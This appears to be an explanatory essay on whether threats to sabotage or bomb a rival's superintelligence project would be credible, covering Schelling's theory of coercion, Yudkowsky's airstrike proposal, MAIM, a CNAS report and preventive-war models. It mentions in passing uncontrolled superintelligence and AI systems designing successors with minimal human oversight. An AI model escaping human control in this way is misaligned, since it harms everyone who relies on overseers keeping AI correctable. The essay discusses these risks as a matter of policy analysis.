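# The credibility of threats to use force against a rival's superintelligence project

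## What makes a threat of force credible?

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Some strategists and AI researchers expect that the first state to build it would either gain enormous power over the others or lose control of it and endanger everyone. They propose that governments threaten to disable, by sabotage or military attack, any rival project that comes close. Whether such threats could work depends largely on whether the rival would believe them. Strategists call this a threat's credibility, and they worked out most of the theory during the Cold War, with nuclear weapons in mind.

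Suppose state A learns that state B is close to superintelligence. A threatens to destroy B's data centres, which house the chips B uses to train its AI, unless B stops the project. B has to decide whether A would carry out the threat.

A could have two different reasons for the announcement, and Barnett and Scher (2025) mention both in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*. A may fear that B will succeed and gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that A could no longer resist. Or A may fear that B will build a superintelligence it cannot control, which would do damage beyond B's borders. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit. They regard loss of control as the default outcome and favour an international halt, so they are hardly neutral about how much weight the second fear deserves. But people who favour deterrence over a halt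 share that fear. AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* argues that once AI systems design their successors with minimal human oversight, even B's allies would have cause for alarm.

If B credibly promised never to use its system against A, that would settle the first fear but would not reduce the second. Barnett and Scher give the example of the United States and China somehow committing not to seek a decisive advantage over each other. The two countries might still rush to superintelligence for economic reasons and lose control of it.

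### Deterring, compelling and simply attacking

A could attack without announcing it first. Thomas Schelling, the American economist who supplied much of this field's vocabulary, would have called that brute force rather than coercion. He argues in *The Diplomacy of Violence* that violence is coercive only if the victim anticipates it and can avoid it by giving way. Coercion therefore needs a good deal of credibility, while brute force needs none.

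The most familiar kind of coercion is deterrence, which discourages an act that the other side has not yet taken. Deterrence by punishment threatens harm in response to the act. For example, A might threaten to wreck other parts of B's economy if B begins a final push towards superintelligence. Deterrence by denial convinces the other side that the act would fail, as when A persuades B that its data centres would not survive long enough to finish the job. A threat against the data centres is mostly denial, since the main thing B stands to lose is the project. If B expects to rebuild quickly, the threat amounts to a delay and a large bill, and B may decide that the attempt is still worth making.

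In the example, though, B is already at work, and A wants it to stop. Schelling called the use of a threat to make someone stop or undo what they are already doing compellence. In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, he explains why he thought it harder than deterrence. A deterrent threat can stand indefinitely, but a compellent threat needs a deadline that is soon enough to matter and still leaves the other side time to comply. *National Security Strategy*, a set of university lecture notes by Slantchev (2014), gives an example from the Cuban missile crisis. When Soviet diplomats promised information about their missiles in due course, the American ambassador to the United Nations replied that he would wait until hell froze over. Slantchev calls this reply dramatic and an exceedingly bad strategy, because the Soviets needed only to stall until the missiles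 were operational. B could stall in the same way until its AI was ready. The demand to stop is also vague. A might want B to end its largest training runs or all research on more capable AI, or to delete systems it already has.

If B ignored the deadline and A struck, the strike would be a preventive attack, meaning one that aims to keep a rival from becoming stronger later. It would be preemptive only if A believed that an attack by B was imminent, for example because A had evidence that B was about to use its new system against A's armed forces.

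Any coercive threat also contains a promise, usually unspoken, that the side making the threat will not attack if the other side stops. Strategists call this promise an assurance. In Schelling's example, "One more step and I shoot" gives the other person a reason to stand still only if standing still is safe. An enemy who expects to be attacked anyway has more reason to do the forbidden thing, and to do it sooner.

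A little arithmetic shows how much hangs on the assurance. Say that B puts the chance of an attack at 60% if it carries on and at 50% if it stops. A looks fearsome, yet only the ten-point difference bears on B's choice. More generally, let *p* be the chance of an attack, as B sees it, if B carries on, and *q* the chance if B stops. Let *H* be the harm that an attack would do, for simplicity the same in both cases, and *G* what B expects to gain by carrying on. B then has reason to stop only if

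(*p* − *q*) × *H* > *G*.

A can therefore fail either because B thinks A is bluffing, so *p* is low, or because B thinks A will attack regardless, so *q* is high.

Compellence makes the assurance harder to give. As Schelling puts it, the side that demands a retreat of one mile must also convince its opponent that it will not then demand a second. B would want to know that A will not return with demands about B's older AI systems or chip factories, or use the pause to finish its own superintelligence.

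### Six conditions

Barnett and Scher list what AI deterrence would require, drawing on MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025). *Refining MAIM* critiques Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), the best-known proposal for such deterrence. Their list omits assurance, although elsewhere they ask how states could make credible promises of non-aggression. Adding assurance makes six conditions.

1. *A recognisable red line*, that is, an act or level of capability that A says will bring a response. Schelling (1960), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, advised attaching threats to visible deeds rather than intentions, even at the price of some arbitrariness, as when a law penalises the carrying of weapons rather than their use. "Superintelligence" is a poor red line by this standard. Barnett and Scher offer, as one possibility, the training of a model that reaches some advanced level of cyber ability. B should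 also find it hard to cross the line by degrees. Schelling compares weak commitments to a parent's rule about the water: the child wades in a little at a time, and soon the parent is calling to him not to swim out of sight.

2. *Detection in time.* A has to notice a breach and respond within B's breakout time, which is how long B needs to advance in secret beyond the permitted level. Barnett and Scher think that a large initial training run might be relatively easy to sabotage, while a small amount of further training on an existing model might give A very little warning.

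3. *The ability to do enough harm.* Here the size of a threat and its credibility pull against each other. Schelling held that no threat is too large to deter, since a threat that succeeds never has to be carried out, unless its very size makes it unbelievable. In the terms of the inequality, a threat to answer a training run with nuclear war has a huge *H* and a tiny *p*.

4. *The will to act.* Barnett and Scher leave open whether world leaders would go through with aggressive sabotage, and they call the destruction of data centres a dramatic escalation from current relations between the United States and China.

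5. *Communication.* Slantchev recalls the film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which the Soviet Union builds a device that retaliates automatically against a nuclear attack but neglects to tell the Americans about it. The threat is perfectly sincere and deters nobody. In the case of AI the message would also have to reach whoever can actually halt the project, and those people might be company executives rather than ministers.

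6. *Assurance* that A will leave B alone if B complies.

All six assume that B responds to costs and benefits in the way A expects, an assumption Barnett and Scher also spell out. Schelling remarked that threats often cannot control madmen or small children, but the assumption can also fail when B's leaders are sane. If they believe that losing the race would mean the end of their state, then *G* is so large that hardly any *H* outweighs it. Schelling's remedy in principle was to leave the opponent some tolerable alternative so that he does not react like a trapped lion, but it is far from obvious what a tolerable alternative to superintelligence would look like.

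The conditions can also conflict. Barnett and Scher point out that security at AI projects would have to be strong enough to keep terrorists and other non-state groups from stealing the technology, yet weak enough for rival states to observe the work and interfere with it. B has a strong incentive to keep rival states out as well.

### The commitment problem

Most of the theory concerns the fourth condition, the will to act. Schelling used the word "threat" only for a declaration that one will do something one would plainly prefer not to do when the time came. If A would want to attack anyway once B had crossed the line, Schelling would have called A's announcement a "warning". A landowner who tells a trespasser that he will call the police is giving a warning, while one who says that he will shoot is making a threat. A threat is harder to make credible because the person making it has to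 convince others that he will act against his apparent interests, whereas someone giving a warning only has to convince them of what his interests are, which can itself be difficult.

A two-move game shows why it is so hard to make such a threat credible. B moves first and either stops its project or carries on. If B carries on, A either attacks or accepts the project. B would most like to carry on without being attacked, but it would rather stop than be attacked. A would most like B to stop. The credibility of A's threat depends on whether A would rather attack or accept the project.

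Game theorists solve such a game by backward induction, which means starting from the last move. If A would rather live with B's superintelligence than fight B, A will give in at the second move, whatever it said beforehand. B can predict this, so it carries on. But if A considers B's superintelligence worse than war, B can expect an attack at the second move and will stop. Slantchev's simplified model of the Cuban crisis is an example of the second case. If Soviet ships had run the American blockade, the United States would have preferred fighting to the humiliation of doing nothing, so the Soviet side had reason not to run it.

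Suppose A threatens to attack unless B stops its project, but A would never really attack. If B believes the threat and stops, neither side has reason to change its plan, since B thinks it has avoided a war and A never has to carry out the threat. Game theorists call this a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player can do better by changing its own plan alone. Subgame perfection is a stricter standard. It requires each player's plan to be in that player's interest at every point the game could reach, including points that nobody expects to reach. A's threat fails this standard because A would not want to carry it out if B continued, so a rival who reasons carefully will ignore it. This is an example of the commitment problem, in which a state cannot make others believe a threat or promise that it would later have reason to break.

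Schelling and Slantchev both hold that a threat can be credible even if carrying it out would hurt the threatener more than the target. At the second move, A compares its own position after an attack with its own position after giving in. B's losses matter to that comparison only if A happens to care about them.

A vague red line makes the commitment problem worse. Schelling noted that once a threat has failed to deter, it no longer serves a purpose, and both sides share an interest in avoiding the consequences. If A never said exactly what it would treat as a breach, both governments will be tempted to conclude that B's actions fell just short of one. B can foresee this, which makes the threat less credible from the start.

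The real situation differs from the game mainly in that B does not know A's ranking, which depends on what A's leaders believe about AI. Leaders who see superintelligence as a commercial prize would be unlikely to risk a war over it, while leaders who expect domination or extinction might. So B has to guess what A's leaders believe about a technology that does not exist yet, in addition to the usual guesses about their resolve. A can also try to change its ranking in advance, for instance by staking its reputation on the threat so that backing down would do it more harm.

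### Prediction, belief and advice

It takes different evidence to judge whether states will make such threats, whether their rivals would believe them, and whether making them would be wise. The debate over MAIM tends to mix these questions. Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, reads the proposal as a forecast that great powers will forcibly stop their rivals from racing to superintelligence. The essay in AI Frontiers recommends deterrence as the best option, but part of it responds to critics who doubt that governments would have the foresight to act, which is a dispute about prediction. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, starts with what a state might do on learning of a rival's progress and then judges whether the scheme would succeed.

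An argument can be sound on one of these questions and irrelevant to another. If security officials will grasp the stakes, as the AI Frontiers essay maintains, then threats become more likely and perhaps more believable, but it does not follow that anyone should make them. A government might bluff and not be believed, or it might make a threat that its rival believes completely and responds to by moving its project into a bunker. Barnett and Scher think that a world of mutual sabotage threats may come about by default, but they are unsure how stable it would be, and they rate its risk of war as high, compared with low for the halt they favour.

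## Who has proposed using force against a rival's project?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, brought the idea of using force against a rival's AI project to a wide public in a March 2023 article for *TIME*. An open letter had just asked AI companies to pause their largest training runs for six months, which Yudkowsky thought was far too little. He wanted an indefinite halt that applied to everyone, including the states enforcing it.

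### Air strikes to enforce a worldwide halt

In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (2023), Yudkowsky calls for the shutdown of every large cluster of GPUs, the chips on which companies train the most powerful AI systems. Governments would cap the computing power anyone may use for training and lower the cap as training methods became more efficient. He allows no exceptions, even for governments and militaries. International agreements would keep the banned work from moving abroad, and officials would track every GPU sold.

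The list ends with a proposal to use force against countries outside the agreement. If intelligence showed such a country building a GPU cluster, other governments should fear a shooting war less than a breach of the moratorium, and should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". The agreement's members would therefore threaten any outsider that built a cluster, long before it reached superintelligence. Schelling advised attaching threats to visible acts like this, but a threat triggered so early could also apply to a country that wanted its cluster for weather forecasting.

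Yudkowsky recommended this policy but plainly did not expect it to be adopted. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* he writes that if such a change happened, he and his partner would hold each other and say that a miracle had happened. He also wants diplomats to say openly that preventing extinction by AI matters more than preventing a full nuclear exchange, and that nuclear-armed allies are "willing to run some risk of nuclear exchange" to make large training runs less likely.

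VICE covered that passage under the headline *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI*. The headline fairly describes how Yudkowsky ranks the two disasters, but it misleads about his policy, because he proposed an air strike that might provoke a nuclear reply, not a nuclear attack.

Readers also disagreed about whom Yudkowsky meant to threaten. In the comments under *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader summarized his message as "international treaties with teeth". Another replied that it went considerably further, since Yudkowsky would attack countries whether or not they had signed. The text supports the second reader, because it refers to "a country outside the agreement", and a treaty ordinarily binds only the states that join it.

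Yudkowsky defended the passage in an addendum posted with the article on some forums. He argues that laws and treaties ultimately rest on force, and says he named the force so that people could judge whether a halt was worth using it for. He sees no reason to give up the taboo on using nuclear weapons first. He also thinks governments should announce their intentions early. In his example, Britain, the United States and China come to believe that a large GPU cluster could kill everyone, and Russia starts to build one. They would not let Russia finish, even if they were certain that it would answer an air strike with nuclear weapons. He argues that everyone is safer if Russia knows this beforehand, because otherwise it might believe that its nuclear threat will make the allies back down when they have already decided to strike. He adds that this would be true even if the allies were wrong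 about the cluster.

In Schelling's terms, this is a warning rather than a threat, because the allies would prefer to attack when the moment came. They would have no commitment problem and would only need to communicate that preference. But this argument assumes that three governments are already convinced that a training run could end the world. If they only half believe it, the two-move game applies again, and Russia has to guess which of the two outcomes they would find worse.

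Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, take the same position in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They say governments should try diplomacy first but be ready to strike a data centre that belongs to a nuclear power. Researchers at MIRI have since drafted a treaty based on similar ideas.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The next proposal came from people much closer to industry and government. In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang published *Superintelligence Strategy*. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit; Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google; and Wang then ran Scale AI, which supplies training data. The paper introduced Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a name that echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which neither side could launch a nuclear attack and survive the retaliation.

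Under MAIM, any state that makes an aggressive bid for dominance through AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The three authors, all American, spend some effort persuading American readers that China would do this to the United States.

Their argument starts from the two fears described earlier, that a rival will succeed and that a rival will lose control. *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, an online summary of the strategy, argues that either outcome would threaten other states' security, so they have reason to act without first settling which is more likely. Hendrycks and his co-authors worry most about intelligence recursion, meaning fully autonomous AI research in which AI systems design their successors. They suggest that even a tenfold acceleration would compress a decade of progress into a year. A state that waited to see the outcome might then have no chance to respond.

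*Superintelligence Strategy* claims that MAIM already describes the position of the leading AI powers. It argues that sabotaging a frontier project is easier than protecting one, because the project needs enormous buildings, a great deal of electricity and a large staff, and runs on software that foreign intelligence services know how to penetrate. A state that wants a monopoly on superintelligence must therefore assume that somebody will disable its project before it is finished. On this view, states don't need a treaty. They only have to recognise their situation, and the resulting stalemate would postpone superintelligence.

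This argument relies heavily on the ease of sabotage. If sabotage is that easy, states have the means to disable one another's projects, which is the third of the six conditions. This doesn't show that any government has decided to use those means, or that its rivals think it has. The paper seems to accept this, because it goes on to recommend making each side's readiness to attack common knowledge, which would hardly be necessary if it already were.

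#### The escalation ladder

Strategists use the image of an escalation ladder for an ordered list of responses, from mild to severe. MAIM's has five rungs.

1. *Espionage.* Intelligence agencies find out what a rival's project is doing and which parts of it matter. Nothing breaks at this stage.

2. *Covert sabotage.* Insiders or hackers quietly spoil the work so that the finished system disappoints its makers. The authors compare this to Stuxnet, the malicious software that damaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme.

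3. *Overt cyberattack.* The attacker disrupts a data centre or its power supply openly enough for the victim to notice.

4. *Physical attack on data centres.* The authors write that some leaders may contemplate this if the earlier measures fail, on the grounds that letting one actor dominate or destroy the world would be worse.

5. *Wider hostilities.* In dire circumstances a state might threaten things that have nothing to do with AI, or climb the escalation ladders that already exist between armed powers.

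These rungs serve different purposes. Covert sabotage works best when the victim blames bad luck or its own engineers, but such a victim learns nothing about what will happen next time. This sabotage is brute force in Schelling's sense, and it deters only if the developing state suspects in advance that it is coming. Overt attacks do the attacker more diplomatic harm, but they also show that its threats are serious. The first four rungs mostly serve denial. The fifth is the only one that is plainly punishment, and the only one that could still frighten a state that had made its data centres safe.

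*Superintelligence Strategy* describes physical attacks, the fourth rung of MAIM's escalation ladder, as "likely unnecessary". It predicts that cyberattacks will be enough, and advises states to get better at them so that nobody has to resort to missiles. Bombing is therefore a last resort, or close to one, although a reader who knew MAIM only from Delaney's summary, which mentions strikes on energy infrastructure as well as computing hardware, could easily think it was central. Still, the paper does not rule bombing out. If cyberattacks turned out to be weaker than it predicts, MAIM's credibility would depend on the rungs that states are meant to avoid.

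#### Keeping the standoff stable

"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that MAIM may be the default, but that states should not count on it to remain stable without deliberate effort. The paper's model is the Cold War, when the superpowers accepted limits on missile defence in 1972 because a state that felt safe from retaliation might be tempted to strike first.

The corresponding rule for AI is that states should not harden their data centres, for instance by putting them deep underground. "Superintelligence Strategy" argues that such projects would be slow and ruinously expensive, and that even a rumour of one could convince a rival that it had to act soon. It therefore recommends formal understandings that nobody will try. It also recommends building large data centres far from cities, as the nuclear powers did with many of their missile silos, so that an attack would kill fewer people.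 Fewer expected deaths might also make the threat of a strike easier to believe, which would help MAIM work as a deterrent but leave people living near the data centres to bear the risk.

*Superintelligence Strategy* also recommends that each side make its escalation ladder clear. If China knew what an American cyberattack on a training run was meant to achieve, it would be less likely to mistake the attack for the start of a general war. This only works with governments that weigh the consequences of their actions, so the paper also calls for strict control over who gets AI chips, to keep large numbers of them away from rogue states and extremists. These controls fall under nonproliferation, the second part of its strategy. The third part is competitiveness, in which states keep strengthening their economies and armed forces with AI.

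Rivals need some way to tell a bid for superintelligence from ordinary AI work, such as a data centre that answers customers' questions. "Superintelligence Strategy" argues that the threat of sabotage gives states leverage to demand openness from each other, including inspections. It also suggests that AI systems could do some of the inspecting, though it calls this idea speculative. An AI inspector would examine the code on site and report only whether the facility was building a forbidden kind of model. A human inspector would inevitably learn secrets and might pass them on. It is unclear whether both governments would trust the same AI inspector, or who would build it.

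#### The alternatives the authors reject

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang contrast their strategy with a voluntary moratorium, in which states agree to stop once AI systems show some dangerous ability, such as hacking. They consider this unrealistic because armed forces want those abilities. They add that, without verification, each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret, and that some state would break its word unless threatened with force.

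This objection does not apply to Yudkowsky's proposal, which is a moratorium backed by air strikes. "Superintelligence Strategy", the paper that proposes MAIM, also argues that a promise to stop would fail without enforcement, but it would forbid less. Yudkowsky would ban the large clusters themselves, while under MAIM a state may own as many as it likes, provided its rivals do not come to see a project in them as intolerable.

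Hendrycks and his co-authors also reject an American "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence. In late 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, had recommended such a programme for artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that matches humans across a wide range of tasks, a lower bar than superintelligence. Hendrycks and his co-authors picture a vast computing site in the desert, visible to satellites, and ask why China would wait for it to succeed or for the Americans to lose control of it. People who propose such a project assume, in effect, that China would not treat it as an emergency, while MAIM is partly a prediction that it would.

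#### Is MAIM a prediction or a recommendation?

The proposal's claim about the default describes the present and forecasts what states will do, while its measures to keep that default stable are recommendations. The two can reinforce each other, because a widely read forecast that great powers will sabotage one another's AI projects may persuade them to prepare for it.

The wording has also changed in a way that matters for credibility. *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, the early summary, says that states "may preventively sabotage competing AI projects", while a later version of the text describes them *threatening* sabotage. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, which presents the argument to general readers, likewise says that rivals "might turn to threatening sabotage rather than cede power". Threatening sabotage is coercion, which depends on the rival believing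 the threat, whereas a preventive attack doesn't need to be believed in advance. The evidence that states could carry out sabotage bears much more directly on preventive attack than on coercion.

### The United States against a Chinese AGI

Both proposals so far would apply to any state, but Jacob Stokes names the two countries. He helps direct research on Indo-Pacific security at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, and served on the national security staff under President Obama. CNAS published his report, *Superpowers and AGI*, on 27 August 2026. The report discusses AGI throughout, so the development that might bring a response could arrive well before superintelligence.

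Stokes assumes, rather than predicts, that AGI is imminent or already exists, and asks what would follow for the United States and China. He considers four successive phases: both countries are pursuing AGI, one is on the cusp of it, only one has it, and both have it. He warns that the phases may blur if nobody can observe the moment AGI emerges.

Stokes discusses the use of force when one state, the "laggard state", has fallen behind. This state could try to sabotage the leader's AGI systems by physical infiltration or cyberattack, according to a passage quoted in Wilkins (2026), *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*. Wilkins takes the laggard to be the United States, but the quoted words would fit China just as well, and on most accounts China is behind. The research group Epoch AI puts the American lead in frontier models at some months.

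Stokes thinks that cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". Dir.bg's *Съветник на Обама*, a Bulgarian news report, gives his reason in translation: states have to some extent come to treat cyberattacks as normal practice below the threshold of war. He says that conventional munitions could destroy a data centre, but that bombing one would cross a line that the United States and China have never crossed with each other. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* quotes him as saying that missiles and bombs, the last option, "would be the most dangerous and carry the most escalation risk".

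Stokes's options include preventive strikes before China has AGI and attacks on the data centres that train and run a Chinese AGI, according to a Chinese article carried by 华侨网 (Huaqiao, 2026), a news site for overseas Chinese, under a headline calling the idea utterly reckless. A surprise breakthrough by a Chinese developer, which Stokes fears could give China new cyber weapons, might prompt such strikes. CNAS also recommends that the United States prepare to reverse engineer or steal the technology in case China develops it first.

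An attack before AGI existed would be preventive, and the United States could in principle threaten it first and give China a chance to stop. A threat made after AGI existed would be compellence of a harder kind, because it would have to make China switch off or surrender something it already had. By then, China might also have better cyber weapons than the United States.

Stokes does not recommend that the United States carry out or threaten such strikes. The relevant recommendation in *Superpowers and AGI* is an exercise in which officials would play through a scenario to learn "when and how the United States might intervene" against a Chinese AGI project. The paper also recommends diplomatic channels with China on AI and better ways to track progress towards AGI. According to Huaqiao, Stokes said at an online event after publication that the Pentagon, the National Security Agency and other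 agencies should start working out what intelligence would justify such action.

A government could conclude from such an exercise that no strike would be worth the risk. But the exercise would also make a later threat more believable, because working out its targets and its evidence is part of how a government would prepare for a real strike. Asking when and how to strike is also slightly different from asking whether to strike.

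Stokes's own premise in the CNAS report, that AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance, weakens the case for force. He argues that a state would have to put AGI to work at a reasonable cost, and that it might fail. MAIM depends on rivals seeing a successful project as a danger to their survival. If American leaders shared Stokes's view, they would have less reason to go to war over AGI, and China would have less reason to believe they would.

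### How the CNAS report was received

Headlines went further than Stokes did. TechRadar's began with "Bomb Chinese data centers". The AI-generated summary in OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), an entry in an AI incident monitor, calls the strikes a recommendation. Dir.bg's headline said the United States would bomb the data centres if it lost the race. Wilkins came closer to Stokes's position, writing that it was time to "consider" strikes. TechRadar and Wilkins also report that Stokes regards AGI as inevitable, a claim he expressly declines to make.

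The reaction in China was angry. 观察者网 (Guancha, 2026), a Chinese news site, put the same charge of utter recklessness in its headline. The version on Huaqiao says that a think tank's report is not a US government decision, but that such talk still poisons the atmosphere. It also quotes an American critic, William Hartung of the Project on Government Oversight, who warned of a shooting war between two nuclear powers and called it extremely reckless to attack data centres over how China might use them in future.

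Global Times' *Military strikes on China’s data centers?* is harsher. The newspaper, which belongs to the Chinese Communist Party's main press group, calls talk of armed force against civilian infrastructure indistinguishable from terrorism. It says Stokes floated a "preemptive strike", although his scenario involves no imminent Chinese attack and the Chinese text on Huaqiao uses the word for "preventive". It also emphasizes CNAS's closeness to power. Kurt Campbell, who helped found the think tank, later coordinated Indo-Pacific policy at the White House, and the newspaper thinks the idea could conceivably reach the White House too.

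The Global Times editorial suggests how a threat might sound in Beijing, though it is weak evidence of what Chinese leaders think and was obviously useful as propaganda. It presents the strikes as the extreme end of a long American effort to contain Chinese technology, and warns that any country's supercomputers, chip plants or power grids could be next. A reader who accepted that account would expect American pressure to continue whether or not China stopped at AGI. In the terms used earlier, that reader would raise their estimate of *q*, the chance of an attack on a state that complies, as well as *p*.

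Stokes asks how the United States might stop China from developing AGI while continuing to pursue it itself. If China complied, it would be leaving AGI development to the country that had threatened it. Under Yudkowsky's plan, by contrast, the states making the threat would have shut down their own clusters, and under MAIM an American bid for dominance would be as liable to sabotage as a Chinese one.

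Other states might also make such threats. *Can the U.S. and China Deny AI*, an online essay built around a quantitative model of attacks on computing power, raises the question of what military options middle powers have for slowing both the United States and China. Its author does not answer the question or urge anyone to attack.

The table sets the three main proposals side by side.

| Proposal | Who would threaten whom | Over what act | By what means | Prediction or recommendation |
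|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, 2023 | Members of an international halt, against any country outside it | Building a large GPU cluster | Air strike, accepting some risk of nuclear war | Recommendation |
| MAIM (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang), 2025 | Any major AI power, against any other | A bid for dominance through AI, above all by intelligence recursion | Espionage, covert sabotage and cyberattack; physical strikes "likely unnecessary"; wider hostilities in dire circumstances | Both: a forecast of what states will do, with advice on keeping it stable |
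| Stokes, CNAS, 2026 | The United States, against China | Approaching or reaching AGI | Sabotage and cyberattack; missiles and bombs as the most dangerous option | Recommends an exercise to study intervention, not an attack |

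## Would a state carry out the threat?

Suppose that A's leaders learn from their intelligence services that B has crossed A's red line. They must choose between attacking the project and living with it. Political scientists have a theory relevant to such choices, which they developed to explain why states sometimes start wars against rivals who have not attacked them.

### Why a state might fight now rather than later

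War destroys things that both sides value, so two governments that understand their situation should usually be able to find a settlement that each prefers to fighting. James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) examines why they sometimes fail. One reason is that each side knows its own strength and resolve better than the other does, and gains by exaggerating them. Another is a commitment problem. A state that is about to become much stronger can promise to treat its rival fairly, but nothing will hold it to that promise once it is strong.

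An example with invented numbers shows how this can lead to war. A and B are dividing something worth 100, of which 10 arrives now and 90 arrives after B has grown stronger. If they fight, the winner takes everything, but each side loses 10 whoever wins. A has a 60% chance of winning a war now, so A expects 50 from it and B expects 30. A peaceful split of 60 to 40 would leave both better off. But once B has grown stronger, A would have only a 10% chance of winning, and B could expect 71 from a war over the remaining 90. B would then have no reason to accept less than 71, so A would get at most 29 from peace, even if B let it have all of the first 10. A therefore does better by fighting now, when it can expect 50.

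Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) explains that bargaining breaks down when the rising state's prospects in a war improve by more than the two sides would save by keeping the peace. In the example, peace saves 20 and B's prospects improve by 41. If A's chance of winning had dropped only from 60% to 58%, B could have offered A enough to prevent a war. Speed matters for the same reason, because a state that rises in small steps can offer its rival concessions at each one.

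A decisive strategic advantage for B would be close to the extreme case, because A's chances of winning a later war would fall towards zero. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect that intelligence recursion could produce such an advantage very quickly. B may sincerely intend to leave A alone, and a promise of restraint might help a little, but by then no outside power could enforce the promise.

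The outcome of the two-move game described earlier depended on A's commitment problem. Preventive-war theory adds B's commitment problem, which makes the threat more credible. The less B can commit to its future behavior, the more A will want to attack, and the less A has to prove its resolve. In Schelling's terms, A's threat becomes a warning. This holds only if A's leaders foresee the shift in power and think they can stop it without intolerable losses.

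### When an attack would pay

Those judgements fit into a simple condition. Let *p* now be the chance, as A's leaders see it, that B's project ends in domination or loss of control, and let *L* be the loss to A if it does. Let *q* be the chance that an attack would prevent this, and *C* the cost that A expects from retaliation. (In the earlier inequality about B's choice, *p* and *q* stood for B's estimates of the chance of an attack.)

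If A does nothing, its expected loss is *p* × *L*. If A attacks, the danger remains only where the attack fails, but A also has to bear the retaliation, so its expected loss is *p* × (1 − *q*) × *L* + *C*. Attacking is the better choice when

*p* × *q* × *L* > *C*.

In this example, which uses invented numbers, the loss is 100, an attack has a 50% chance of working, and attacking carries a 10% risk of a war in which A would lose 200, so *C* is 20. Attacking is then worthwhile only if A's leaders put *p* above 0.4. The table changes one or two of the numbers at a time.

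| Case (all numbers invented) | *L* | *q* | *C* | Attack pays if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 100 | 0.5 | 20 | 0.40 |
| B hardens its data centres | 100 | 0.3 | 20 | 0.67 |
| B hardens them further | 100 | 0.2 | 20 | 1.00, so never |
| The risk of war is 20%, not 10% | 100 | 0.5 | 40 | 0.80 |
| A's leaders think the loss would be as bad as the war | 200 | 0.5 | 20 | 0.20 |
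| A uses a cyberattack that is less likely to work but risks little | 100 | 0.2 | 2 | 0.10 |

A threshold of 0.4 is high for a danger that nobody has ever seen. A's leaders would have to believe that disaster was almost as likely as not, and be sure enough of that to risk a war. Leaders who thought the disaster would mean extinction would have a much lower threshold.

The cyberattack in the last row is worth carrying out at a much lower *p* than a missile strike is. B should therefore find threats low on the escalation ladder more credible than those high on it. But in this example the most credible attack also fails four times out of five, and B may be willing to put up with it.

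*p* and *q* would also change as the project progressed. *p* probably rises as B gets closer to superintelligence, because A sees more evidence of what B's systems can do, although A may have trouble interpreting it. *q* probably falls, because B has had time to disperse and protect its work, though how much damage an attack could do is disputed.

Suppose that *p* rises from 0.2 early on to 0.5 in the middle and 0.8 near the end, while *q* falls from 0.5 to 0.45 and then to 0.2. With *L* at 100, an attack would be worth 10 at the first stage, 22.5 at the second and 16 at the third. If *C* stays at 20, an attack would be worthwhile only at the second stage. If B had hardened its data centres sooner, so that *q* was already 0.35 by the second stage, an attack then would be worth 17.5, and attacking would not be worthwhile at any stage.

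So the threat may become believable only late, when an attack is less likely to work. A would do best to strike early, but its leaders are least convinced of the need at that stage. B can make this worse for A by hurrying through the middle stage or by hardening its project early. *C* might also rise if B's new AI systems gave it better means of retaliation.

### What leaders would have to believe

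Burdette and Demelash (2025) studied this decision in more detail in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. RAND, a nonprofit American research organisation, also published the study, as *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. It concerns AGI, so the shift in power they consider could begin before superintelligence.

Their framework has four main variables, which Clark (2025) quotes from the RAND version in *Import AI 430*. The first is the kind of shift in power that leaders expect. The next two are how well preventive strategies would work and what they would cost, which correspond roughly to *q* and *C*. The fourth is whether leaders regard conflict with the rival as inevitable, where conflict includes excessive demands that the stronger rival makes without going to war. In the simple condition, this variable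 is part of *p*. Britain would presumably worry less about an American superintelligence than China would, even if both expected it to be equally powerful.

According to Burdette and Demelash, a preventive attack is most likely if leaders believe that AGI will rapidly bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages, and that the first state to get it will keep its lead. Leaders with these beliefs would expect the kind of large, fast shift in power that motivates an attack in preventive-war theory. If AGI spread slowly through the economy and the armed forces, a state that had fallen behind might feel that it still had time.

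Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, concludes that a lot depends on whether national leaders are "AGI-pilled", meaning convinced that the technology will transform the world. He sees a dilemma for people who advise governments, because informing leaders about powerful AI seems obviously right, but leaders who are convinced may also become more willing to attack. The threat's credibility depends on that willingness.

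Burdette and Demelash worked through three scenarios and judged the probability of war to be low. They also found that a state would be more likely to start a preventive war to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival's. This is nearly the reverse of the usual picture, in which the state that has fallen behind attacks the leader.

The attack condition suggests why a state with a monopoly on AGI might be readier to attack than a state without AGI. Its leaders don't have to speculate about what AGI can do, so they may be surer of *p*. AGI might also help the state attack effectively and limit the retaliation. A state without AGI would be attacking on the basis of a forecast, against an opponent that might soon be better armed. If this is right, a threat from the leader against a follower is more credible than the threat the MAIM paper mostly discusses, Chinese sabotage of an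 American bid for dominance.

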